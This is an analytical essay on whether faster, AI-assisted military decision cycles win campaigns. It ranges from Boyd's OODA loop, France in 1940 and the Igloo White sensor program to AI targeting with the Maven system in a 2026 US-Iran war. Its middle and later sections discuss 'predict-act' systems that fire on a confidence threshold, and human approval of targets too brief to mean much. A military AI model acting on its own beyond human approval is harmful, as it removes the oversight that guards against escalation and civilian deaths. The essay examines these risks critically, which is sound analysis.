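It is much less clear that faster cycles win campaigns, and some of the best evidence against the claim comes from Boyd. He observed that every level of a force, from the platoon to the theater, has its own cycle, and that the cycle lengthens as a commander tries to control more levels and more detail. In his account of the German infiltration tactics of 1918, small units broke through quickly, but their faster cycle did not speed up the corps and armies above them, and the offensives failed at that level. The assault troops were exhausted, supplies could not keep up, and headquarters was slow to identify and reinforce successful advances. General Erich Ludendorff also tended to send his reserves against the hardest resistance.

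For a similar reason, Daniels doubts that the loop scales up at all. When many people work through loops at different speeds, each depends on the others, and there are more places where something can go wrong. The British officer Jim Storr goes further and denies that there is a loop. A division takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so a literal loop would last 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster, because they observed, oriented and acted all the time and made decisions only occasionally. If Storr is right, shortening a division's "cycle" may not have a clear meaning.

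RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) claims that automating decisions speeds up the whole cycle. In this commentary, written a few months before his more cautious policy note, Raska predicts that AI systems will run the loop almost instantly within two decades. His example is Ukraine, where software flags targets in drone footage in seconds, a task that might take people hours. The software saves time in observation and orientation, but it is decision support, because the commander still decides what to do about the targets. Whether automating that decision would speed up the operation depends on how much of the total time it takes, as the speed-up formula in the previous section shows.

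### Whether software can do the orienting

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) gives the fullest argument against automating orientation, which a supporter of automated command could propose while accepting everything Boyd wrote about it. Johnson writes that machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, but war supplies little good data, and an enemy will change the rules to win. People can look for the best explanation of something new even when it matches nothing in their experience. He also thinks it is futile to confine automation to minor tactical decisions, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. His examples of what machines handle badly are mostly questions of command, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace.

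Part of this argument is dated, because Johnson had in mind algorithms with narrow tasks and fixed training data, and the best models of 2026 handle unfamiliar problems far better. His point about the enemy has held up better. A more capable model still has to work from reports that someone may have falsified, and it has no past examples to learn from when the enemy invents a new trick. Human commanders have this problem too. Johnson shows that machines can orient badly, but he does not compare their mistakes with those of tired officers looking at the same reports.

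Raska worries that when several AI systems interpret the same events, some may be more reliable than others, and a commander who sees only their combined output may not know which parts to trust. He calls this a "digital fog of war". Suppose one program labels a truck a missile launcher and a second program uses that label to predict an attack. The commander now seems to have two separate warnings, but both depend on the first program's guess about the truck.

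White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, thinks the armed forces are already dismantling the loop. In his account, software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fuses its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. It then starts predicting what the enemy will do. Finally, the decision step disappears, leaving what he calls "predict-act". The system predicts an event, attaches a confidence score and acts by itself if the score passes a threshold. People decide only beforehand, when they set that threshold.

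White warns that such a system acts on predictions without understanding the reasons for them. An enemy could feed it false signals to provoke a response, and two such systems could trigger each other's responses. He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame at RAND, a US research institute, in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals of de-escalation. White's remedies include setting a higher threshold for acting in an unclear crisis than in a fast defensive battle, and defaulting to restraint when the situation is uncertain.

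His examples do not quite show that predict-act is already used in command. The F-35's display is decision support, and a Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack under jamming is an example of weapon autonomy. Only the air-defense systems he mentions, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, choose targets and fire without a person deciding each case, a point already conceded in the previous section.

A commenter on White's essay makes a better Boydian objection than White does, arguing that a fused picture is improved observation, and that treating it as orientation skips the step in which people question their own model of the situation. The confidence score has the same flaw, because it reflects training data and assumptions about the enemy from months or years earlier. A system could report, say, 98 percent confidence in a pattern that the enemy abandoned last week.

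### 360 decisions before the first result

The feedback paths in Boyd's diagram create a limit that has nothing to do with how intelligent the software is. Suppose a system chooses a target every minute, and reports of the damage take six hours to come back. The number of decisions it makes before learning the result of the first is

decisions before feedback = reporting delay / time between decisions = 360 minutes / 1 minute = 360

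A human commander who chose a target every half hour would make 12 in the same period.

Whether the larger number is worse depends on the kind of mistake. If one choice in ten is wrong for unrelated reasons, the system makes 36 mistakes and the commander about one, but the error rate is the same and the system also makes 324 good choices. When the choices share an assumption, they can all be wrong together. If both the system and the commander mistake a new type of decoy for a real launcher, the commander wastes 12 decisions before the first report arrives and the system wastes 360.

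The slowness of physical action would limit the harm. The imaginary air force in the previous section could strike 400 targets a day, or about 100 in six hours. The other 260 attacks would still be waiting when the report came in, and someone could cancel them, but then the system would have gained nothing by choosing them so early. It could sensibly wait for the results of its first few strikes, but it would then decide no faster than the damage reports arrived.

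Faster reports may be the better investment. Cutting the delay from six hours to 30 minutes would reduce blind decisions from 360 to 30 without slowing the system. Missile defense already has this advantage, because radar can show within seconds whether an interceptor has hit. A force can therefore automate quick decisions most safely where it can also see their results quickly.

A long run of success makes the problem harder to notice. In Small Wars Journal's *Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (2026), the psychologist Brandt Smith imagines a unit whose AI-assisted targeting works well until the enemy changes its habits. As the results get worse, the analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data, but they don't question the model, because it used to work. Smith adds a small computer simulation in which agents keep using a once-successful strategy after their environment has changed.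 He presents it as an illustration, so it shows how the delay can arise but not how often it happens in real units.

### The reply from Boyd's defenders

Boyd's defenders would say that much of this criticism misrepresents him. He cared about tempo, the rate at which a force completes effective actions relative to its enemy, rather than the speed of any single decision. Boyd's collaborator Richards (2018) quotes a description of operating inside the enemy's loop as changing the situation faster than the opponent can comprehend, with the aim of disorienting them. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, examines the stages of collapse that Boyd listed, which run from uncertainty and doubt through confusion and fear to panic and chaos.

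A hypothetical example shows the difference between speed and tempo. Suppose a force changes the situation every three hours and its enemy needs two hours to understand each change, so the enemy can keep up. If the force halves its own time to 90 minutes, each change arrives before the enemy has understood the last one. Deception that doubles the enemy's time to four hours would produce the same ratio between the two times without the force deciding any faster. Boyd wanted both, and wrote of compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's.

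Skeptics should grant that speed can serve Boyd's purpose, but beyond some point the gain shrinks. An enemy already too confused to respond will not become much more confused if the next order takes one second instead of ten minutes. Daniels adds that a force can get so far ahead that its decisions no longer reflect what the enemy is doing, when it would do better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage.

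Johnson reports that critics call the loop unoriginal, too abstract and hard to test. He answers that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt. That is a fair defense, but it weakens Boyd's loop as support for the forcing argument. An analogy cannot show how much a faster decision is worth in battle, which has to be judged from wars.

### France in 1940

The German victory over France is probably the best-known case for the value of tempo. Boyd believed that the Germans repeatedly got inside their enemies' loops, and quoted General Günther Blumentritt's principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage". The facts in the previous section fit this reading, especially the French orders that were out of date when they arrived. But Boyd traced the German speed to officers with the same training and outlook, who understood one another without long instructions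 and so could act on their own judgment, rather than to faster decisions by headquarters.

Historians also disagree about how much tempo explains. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, argues that Germany had no prepared strategy of lightning war and that the campaign was a gamble that paid off partly because Guderian and others went beyond their orders. The American historian Ernest May puts more weight on the Allies' failure to imagine an attack through the Ardennes. They were at least as strong as the Germans by most measures, and he thinks they would probably have stopped the attack if they had expected it there. Robert Doughty, a historian of the French army, points to the French doctrine of "methodical battle", which relied on central control and careful preparation and left officers badly prepared to improvise.

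All three allow that speed mattered somewhat. May notes that German planners counted on a slow Allied response, and Doughty explains why it was slow. But if May is right, the Allies' decisive error was one of orientation, made before the first German tank crossed the border. A faster French headquarters would have helped most after the Germans crossed the Meuse, when a prompt counterattack might have caught the bridgehead while it was weak. Even then, the counterattack would have needed reserves close enough to attack and commanders who believed the reports.

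Boyd's own list of lightning campaigns includes failures, which makes it a useful check on the case for deciding faster. He counts Poland, France and the Balkans among the German successes, and Russia in the winter of 1941–42, North Africa in 1942 and Russia again in the summer of 1943 among the defeats. The last German failure on the list is the Ardennes offensive of 1944–45. The Germans attacked through the same forests as in 1940 and surprised the Allies again, but this time their tanks ran short of fuel, and the Allies had reserves they could move quickly to the threatened roads.

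## Igloo White and later attempts to automate the path from sensor to strike

In a 1969 speech, quoted in the Vietnam War Commemoration's *U.S. Sensor Technology in the Vietnam War*, General William Westmoreland predicted that armies would soon locate, track and target an enemy almost instantly, using data links, computers and automated fire control. The US Air Force was already trying something like this in Laos. From late 1967 until it wound down in 1972, Igloo White used sensors to detect trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to South Vietnam. Computers in Thailand helped turn the signals into targets. The program is a good test of the value of faster processing because Air Force records show how many targets were lost between detection and attack.

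### Why McNamara wanted a barrier

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam begun in 1965. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, explains that the bombing had neither broken the Hanoi government's will nor cut off its supplies, most of which came from factories abroad. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested blocking infiltration instead with a barrier of barbed wire and mines. McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists, to assess the idea in a summer study. They agreed that the bombing had little effect on the fighting in the South, and described a barrier of sensors and small mines that aircraft would lay and patrol.

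The Jasons estimated the cost at perhaps $800 million, not counting aircraft. McNamara told President Johnson that a larger scheme, which included fences and troops, would cost about $1 billion. Both figures were forecasts rather than the final cost of Igloo White. The Jasons also warned that the North Vietnamese might trick the sensors, sweep the mines or find new routes.

Senior commanders disliked the plan. Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, thought a fence would be useless without men to cover it with fire. The Marines began the ground barrier south of the demilitarized zone but never finished it, and only the part of the plan in Laos survived. In January 1968 the ground barrier's sensors were sent to help defend the Marines' besieged base at Khe Sanh.

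### From a sensor to a strike

The most common sensor was a 25-pound dart that buried itself in the ground, with only an antenna that looked like a plant showing above the surface, and detected the vibrations of passing trucks. Others hung in the trees from parachutes and picked up sound. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along a road. Each active sensor sent its own code to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in eastern Thailand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the center had two IBM 360-65 computers, the most powerful then available.

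Gatlin (1968), in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)*, describes what happened next. Gatlin, an Air Force colonel, watched the center at work in March 1968. Every five minutes a computer printed a new sheet for each of four target assessment officers, most of them lieutenants, showing which sensors had been active during the previous 50 minutes. The officers looked for activations that moved along a road in sequence. If trucks set off two sensors a distance d apart, with a time t between the two signals, then

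speed = d / t

If the sensors are 340 meters apart and the signals come 72 seconds apart, the trucks are moving at about 4.7 meters a second, or 17 kilometers an hour. They will reach a strike zone three kilometers down the road in just under 11 minutes. The officer could also estimate the number of trucks from how long each sensor stayed active.

He then sent the target to the operations room, which passed it by voice radio to an airborne command post. If the command post had a forward air controller to spare, it sent him to look for the trucks and direct strike aircraft onto them. So a lieutenant decided whether the pattern was a convoy, the command post decided whether to respond, and a pilot usually had to see the target. Igloo White was decision support under the definitions used here. In the dry season of 1968–69, the center directed a daily allotment of aircraft itself, but its staff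 still chose the targets.

*Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports that aircraft might arrive within five minutes of a detection if circumstances warranted, but that was a best case. *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia*, a study for the Defense Department by Johnson, Joyce and colleagues (1974), describes special quick-reaction aircraft in the winter of 1971–72 that were supposed to hit certain blocked roads within 60 minutes of a sensor alarm. Adding sensors could involve longer delays. In early 1968 the US embassy in Laos had to approve each new string, which took three or four days on average, and one request had waited more than two weeks.

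The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* says that aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos and that 80 percent worked after landing. Far fewer were active at any one time, because their batteries ran down within weeks. Of the 886 sensors that aircraft had dropped on the truck routes since December 1967, only 177 were still active on March 23, 1968.

### Where the targets dropped out

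In January 1968 the center reported about 1,200 possible groups of trucks to the airborne command post. Gatlin lists what became of them.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---:|
| No visual contact | 374 |
| Strikes already in progress | 328 |
| Bad weather over the target | 155 |
| No forward air controller available | 138 |
| Other operations in the area | 104 |
| No strike aircraft, or aircraft diverted to a better target | 15 |
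| Confirmed by a forward air controller | 79 |

The bottleneck was the supply of aircraft. Nearly half of the reports, 585, failed because aircraft were unavailable or already busy in the area. Forward air controllers were finding more trucks by eye than the available aircraft could attack, and Gatlin calls the sensors "almost redundant" under those conditions. From December 1967 to late March 1968, the center made 3,964 reports. Forward air controllers confirmed 446 of them, and aircraft struck 370.

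The 374 cases in which nobody saw a truck are harder to interpret. Trees or darkness probably hid some convoys, but the signals were also ambiguous. Bombs, gunfire, thunder and animals could all set off a sensor, and some sensors went off for no apparent reason. The officers rarely learned which of their guesses had been right. Every officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback, and the low confirmation rate made them less willing to report targets. A faster computer would have increased the number of guesses they had to make without providing that feedback.

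They also needed to know exactly where the sensors had landed. For one type of aircraft, the average error along the flight path ranged from 262 to 715 meters, depending on the fortnight. Crews photographed each drop so that analysts could plot the true position, but Johnson and colleagues report that the center could not always determine it. In the example above, if the sensors were really 540 meters apart, the trucks would be traveling at 27 kilometers an hour and would reach the strike zone almost four minutes early.

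Even a correct sensor report gave only a rough location. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not pinpoint each truck, so aircraft covered the whole zone with area weapons. Laser-guided bombs were more accurate. By the end of January 1970, crews had released 800 at night and scored 442 direct hits. But someone had to find each target first and keep a laser on it.

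The center's last big project had similar trouble. After North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972, the center tried to find heavy guns by comparing when the sound of a shot reached three sensors. Locating a gun usually took no more than 20 minutes, and converting the location for the aircraft's navigation equipment took up to ten more. Air Force Systems Command had warned that nobody had tested the method amid battlefield noise. The computer scientist David Parnas later raised much the same kind of objection to missile-defense software. The project used more than 700 sensors, at an estimated cost of $5.2 million, and contributed to 204 air strikes. Nalty reports that the center could not prove its data had led directly to the destruction of any gun.

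### What the North Vietnamese did about it

According to US records, the North Vietnamese countered the campaign by moving mostly at night, hiding and dispersing their depots, and building bypasses around bombed stretches of road. By November 1971 they had added 400 miles of road in the Laotian panhandle during the wet season. They also brought in more antiaircraft guns and, by early 1971, surface-to-air missiles. Ground fire hindered the planting of sensors as well as the bombing. By March 1968 a Navy squadron that planted them had lost three of its 12 aircraft, and its crews could fly only over the safer western part of the area.

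Some of the best-known stories have less support. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees to deceive the sensors, but it cites no document or witness for either trick. Urine could have fooled only the chemical sensors, and most of the sensors detected sound or vibration. Animals could set off a vibration sensor, but they did so without anyone driving them. There is better evidence that soldiers removed sensors by hand. The Air Force played a Senate committee a recording in which a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor and the tree fell on them. The recording does not show how often soldiers removed sensors.

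### Counting the trucks

After an attack, strike aircraft crews and forward air controllers reported what they had seen, and reconnaissance aircraft sometimes photographed the site. At night the crews looked for fires and explosions. There were no US ground troops in Laos to count the wrecks, and a crew flying over a damaged truck could not easily tell whether it could soon be repaired.

The claims rose quickly. The table uses Johnson and colleagues' figures for three dry-season campaigns. The last column cuts the pilots' claims by 75 percent, the discount that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*.

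| Dry season | Trucks sighted | Attack sorties | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged | Claims after the 75% discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1968–69 | 49,000 | 72,258 | 6,108 | 1,527 |
| 1969–70 | 43,426 | 54,930 | 9,845 | 2,461 |
| 1970–71 | 42,478 | 53,628 | 20,556 | 5,139 |

Claims more than doubled in the last season, although crews flew slightly fewer sorties and reported slightly fewer trucks. Claims rose from 12 percent of sightings in 1968–69 to 48 percent in 1970–71. Johnson and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to gunships (transport aircraft fitted with guns and night sensors), which had become much better at hitting trucks. That may explain much of the increase, but the sightings could include the same truck several times, so about one claim for every two sightings looks very high.

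A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in April 1971 that most US officials discounted the claims by about 30 percent, and that the previous year's total exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. But the 75 percent discount was arbitrary, and crews sometimes underreported. One night in January 1970, bad weather hid the results of 23 attacks, and the crews claimed four fires and a silenced gun. Later photographs indicated that the attacks had also destroyed 19 trucks.

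The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has defended the claims. He found that the number of trucks the Air Force said it destroyed in Laos roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported from its allies. He considers this a reason not to dismiss the claims outright, though not proof of them. But if the claims are accurate, North Vietnam was replacing its trucks about as fast as the Air Force destroyed them.

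The totals also don't measure what the sensors contributed. Gunship crews mostly found their own targets, and Johnson and colleagues estimate that Igloo White helped locate 15 percent of the trucks that aircraft struck in 1968–69.

### Supplies that got through

The campaign was meant to reduce the supplies reaching South Vietnam, so the tonnage that arrived is a better measure than truck counts. According to Air Force estimates, 45,119 tons entered Laos in the dry season of 1968–69 and 8,537 tons, or 19 percent, reached South Vietnam. The share rose to 35 percent the next season and fell to 12 percent in 1970–71. North Vietnamese troops consumed some of the rest in Laos and stored some for later, so bombing did not destroy all of it.

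Another weakness of the estimates is that they relied heavily on Igloo White. Johnson and colleagues call the sensors the best available measure of the traffic but say there were too few to calculate the flow fully. Whole routes had no sensors, so supplies that left Laos by an unmonitored road could go uncounted, which would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

Air Force officers disagreed about the results at the time. *USAF Operations in Laos* (Clay, 1972), the Pacific Air Forces' own study, describes a dispute over the heavy bombing of the roads into Laos in late 1970. Some thought it had done little to the enemy, while others believed that, together with unusually heavy rain, it had delayed the season's supply effort. Johnson and colleagues conclude that air attacks imposed heavy costs and delays, but that enough supplies still arrived to support more fighting than the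 US and South Vietnam could accept. Nalty is harsher, writing that the campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy because of jungle cover, North Vietnamese resilience, limited technology and poor information about the trail.

### The case for Igloo White

The sensors did detect traffic, and they were the only way to collect intelligence on the trail around the clock and in any weather. In December 1970 they picked up heavy traffic near the deserted village of Ban Bak, and this led pilots to a large storage site. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration, ten days of strikes there destroyed about 46 trucks and 1,000 tons of supplies.

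Seventh Air Force, which ran the air campaign, also gave the system some credit. It calculated that, after allowing for heavier traffic, its attacks on trucks were 3.8 times as effective in December 1967 as a year earlier, measured by trucks destroyed. Its analysts attributed the improvement partly to the sensors and partly to night-vision scopes, better tactics and more observation aircraft. Gatlin adds that counting only kills traceable to a sensor would undervalue the system, since pilots and sensors often found the same trucks at the same time.

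Khe Sanh is probably the best evidence in Igloo White's favor. Between January 22 and March 24, 1968, the center passed 2,377 possible targets to the Marines there. They confirmed firing artillery at 136, though Gatlin thinks many more attacks went unreported. Their commander, Colonel David Lownds, told a Senate hearing that without the sensors his casualties would have almost doubled. That is one officer's estimate, but the sensors worked better there because the area was small, the guns were already in range, and the North Vietnamese had to come close to attack. The slow physical work had been done beforehand, so earlier warning could lead directly to earlier fire.

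### What better recognition would change

Analysts in 1968 worked from marks on a printout, whereas a modern system can pick out a truck in video. The January 1968 figures give a rough idea of how much this ability might have helped. If all 374 reports with no visual contact were real convoys, and better recognition had let the pilots find every one, confirmed targets would have risen from 79 to 453, or 38 percent of the reports. If all 374 were false alarms, and better software had removed them, the pilots would still have confirmed only 79 targets, about 10 percent of the remaining 819 reports. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In either case, nearly 600 reports would still have gone to aircraft that were busy or unavailable.

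Modern weapons might remove that limit too. A drone can carry both the camera and the warhead, so nobody has to find a spare aircraft after the target appears. Precision weapons would reduce the need to bomb a whole zone, and video would show much more of the damage. Igloo White is therefore poor evidence that a modern targeting system would fail. The AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, which the next section covers, is a better test.

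Igloo White shows that a force can improve one stage and still lose most of its targets at another. Its most effective truck killer, the AC-130 gunship, carried its own sensors and guns, and its crew could usually find and attack a truck without waiting for the center. Shortening the path from sensor to strike helped more than speeding up the center's computers. No improvement in target recognition could have settled whether destroying trucks would stop the war in the South, a question of command that McNamara's successors would have faced even with a perfect truck count.

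### Future Combat Systems and Joint All-Domain Command and Control

Two later US programs tried to connect far more than one set of sensors and aircraft. Future Combat Systems, which entered development in 2003, was the Army's plan for brigades of lighter vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on a single network. Seeing the enemy first was supposed to make up for the vehicles' thinner armor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2008 that the software estimate had almost tripled to about 95 million lines of code, and that the Army had not yet demonstrated the network.

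Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the program in 2009. He doubted that lighter vehicles with better information suited the close fighting of Iraq and Afghanistan, and he criticized the terms of the contract. The main obstacles were thus networks and procurement. The Army had committed to a family of equipment before it knew whether the links between the pieces would work. The program ended before anyone could find out whether its commanders would decide too slowly.

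Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a collection of Pentagon projects to link sensors and weapons across all the services, so that, for example, a Navy ship could fire at a target that an Air Force aircraft had found. In February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first working version was ready. But in April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no overall framework to guide its investments or measure its progress, and that problems with sharing data remained. Judging by that record, problems with data and procurement have held the effort back more than slow human decisions have.

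Supporters of automated command can fairly reply that these programs failed or stalled before reaching the stage where human decisions would matter most. This matters because faster decisions will be worth more if the services solve the problems of data and networks.

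## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The main targeting software in Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign, was the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Much of the evidence about the campaign comes from the Pentagon.

### What Maven did and who decided

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear for only a moment. An AFP explainer carried by Newsmax describes the current system as an overlay that combines satellite images, sensor data, intelligence about enemy troops and the positions of friendly forces. In a demonstration, a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into options for a commander, based on the available aircraft and weapons. Manson (2026) reported in *US military relying on AI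 as tool to speed Iran operations* that more than 150 data sources feed the system. Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, so that people can question Maven in ordinary language.

Maven sped up the early steps of the kill chain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Admiral Cooper said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Crews still had to fly the missions, and people still approved the targets. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Manson that the tools screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He said that commanders chose the targets through a legal process and that the tools did not "make targeting decisions."

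By CENTCOM's account, Maven was decision support. But CENTCOM is not a neutral source, and a person can approve targets so quickly that the approval means little. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who calls the time operators have to review a target "exceedingly small." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

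The number of strikes can't show who is right. If a single team had reviewed a thousand targets one at a time in 24 hours, it would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes. If the teams started weeks before the war, they could have taken much longer. In Manson's report, Hawkins does not say how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

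How much the Pentagon may delegate to AI is also in dispute. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that nobody would use Claude for fully automated strikes. The Pentagon objected and began looking for a replacement. It wanted to keep the option of such strikes, though the dispute does not show that it planned any.

### The number of targets struck

CENTCOM published running totals throughout the campaign. The table uses CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and its later sheets for March 28 and April 6. It also includes CENTCOM figures reported by The Jerusalem Post (2026) and, for days 10 and 33, by Kurdistan24 in *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026) and a report of April 1. The last column shows the average daily increase since the previous row.

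| Date | Day | Targets struck so far | Average per day since previous row | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| February 28 | 1 | 900 | 900 | The Jerusalem Post |
| March 2 | 3 | 1,700 | 400 | The Jerusalem Post |
| March 9 | 10 | 5,000+ | 470 | Kurdistan24 |
| March 12 | 13 | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| March 28 | 29 | 11,000+ | 310 | CENTCOM |
| April 1 | 33 | 12,300+ | 325 | Kurdistan24 |
| April 6 | 38 | 13,000+ | 140 | CENTCOM |

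Most later accounts, including Manson's, put the first day at more than 1,000 targets. The US military announced a total of more than 2,000 after four days, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The average over all 38 days was about 340 a day. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, similarly estimates a "sustainable pace" of 300 to 500 a day.

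These figures are rough. Most of the totals are minimums, so the last row may look low only because of rounding. The fact sheets list types of targets, but they don't define what counts as one target or give the number of targets the strikes destroyed.

### Why the rate fell

The number of new targets struck fell from 900 on the first day to 300 on March 1, then rose to 500 on the third day. Maven was presumably as fast on March 1 as it had been the day before. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the United States chose when to start the war, so planners could have a long target list, loaded aircraft and ships in position ready for the first day, but could not repeat that preparation for the days that followed.

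Aircraft and crews also limited the pace. Small Wars Journal, summarizing the CSIS data, attributes the steadier rate to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that the United States had deployed close to 300 fighters. If they had hit every target themselves, each would have averaged 1 to 1.7 targets a day at a rate of 300 to 500. Some bombers flew round trips from the United States that could take more than 30 hours. Saving an hour of analysis makes little difference when the target is fixed and the bomber needs about 15 hours to reach it.

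Target development is the one item on that list that faster software could have improved, so it counts in favor of automation. But it does not seem to have been the bottleneck by the end. In July, Cooper reportedly said that US forces had left 20 percent of the targets designated for Epic Fury unstruck. If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left over, or nearly ten days of strikes at the average rate. Some may have been too deeply buried to hit or off limits for political reasons. Even so, if thousands of targets were already waiting, software that produced more would not have raised the number of strikes, consistent with the earlier formula for the slowest stage.

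On March 11, President Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target, but more than half of the strikes were still to come. The remaining targets probably did become harder. The Pentagon's new target list in May included underground facilities and dispersed mobile missile launchers, according to The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026).

The targets that appeared during the campaign give supporters of faster targeting a better argument. According to The Free Press Journal, General Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time and US forces attacked them at once. That is almost a third of the total, or about 105 a day. A few minutes can decide whether a strike succeeds against a target like the mobile launcher discussed earlier. Caine did not say how many of the 4,000 would have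 escaped a slower staff. A quick decision was probably worth much less for most of the other 9,000 or so.

### Munitions and interceptors

US forces fired 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first month, compared with 288 in the whole 42-day air campaign against Iraq in 1991, according to CSIS figures in Stars and Stripes (2026). By July they had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles. Replacing these could take nearly four years, according to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets*, which also cites CSIS. At a rate of 1,000 Tomahawks in four years, replacing those fired in the first month would take more than three years.

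The military adapted by switching to cheaper, shorter-range bombs, which it could use because Iran's air defenses had been badly weakened and aircraft could fly closer to their targets. The daily cost of the war fell a good deal, and strikes continued at 300 to 500 a day. The shortage of cruise missiles did not by itself stop the campaign, though it would matter far more against a country with working air defenses.

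Interceptors were harder to replace with something cheaper. The Pentagon estimated in April that US forces had already used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors at over $4 million each, or almost $5 billion in total. CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration* reported in July that US industry could not make munitions as fast as they were being used. The supply of interceptors limits even missile defense, the clearest case for letting machines decide, because a fast computer cannot help a battery that has run out of them.

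A fast decision also doesn't help when nobody has detected the attack. On March 1 an Iranian drone hit a US operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. US and allied forces intercepted most of the attacks in those first hours but did not detect this drone, according to an Army investigation described in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), a repost of CBS News coverage.

### The halt in July

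The United States announced a two-week ceasefire on April 7. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to lead to a final agreement (Güngör, 2026, *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*). The memorandum soon collapsed, and in July US forces bombed Iran's southern coast and the area around the Strait of Hormuz for 13 nights in a row. Trump ordered them to stop on July 24.

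Cooper had advised this earlier in the week. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reports that he said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets were mostly exhausted. Cooper was describing the two-week Hormuz campaign, but O'Connor repeats his assessment as though it applied to all of Iran. One option Cooper offered was to return to major combat and finish the 20 percent left over from Epic Fury. Caine warned that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect US forces and allies.

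According to JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026), news reports attributed the halt to munitions and doubts about the campaign's effectiveness, while Trump said that mediators had asked for it. All of these may have played a part, but whichever mattered most, the halt was a command decision. Trump had to weigh the state of the talks, the stock of interceptors and the likely gain from more bombing, and his view changed over a day or two. A program that found targets faster would not have helped him much. Better forecasts of interceptor use might have, but they too would only have supported his decision.

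The pause lasted only a few days. Axios' *U.S. launches fresh airstrikes in Iran* (2026) reported new attacks on July 29. In August, Trump turned mainly to economic pressure and a naval blockade, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026). The war was still unresolved in early December. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, Iranian officials promised to break the blockade, and Iran was keeping the strait closed to normal shipping. The Times of Israel's *Iran reports multiple tankers catching fire since yesterday after hitting mines* quotes the Revolutionary Guards as saying five tankers had struck mines there in a single day.

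### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that UN and Iranian officials put the dead at at least 168, over 100 of them younger than 12. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Klare gives more than 170.

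The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Anyone who still classified the school as part of the base would have been using information at least ten years old.

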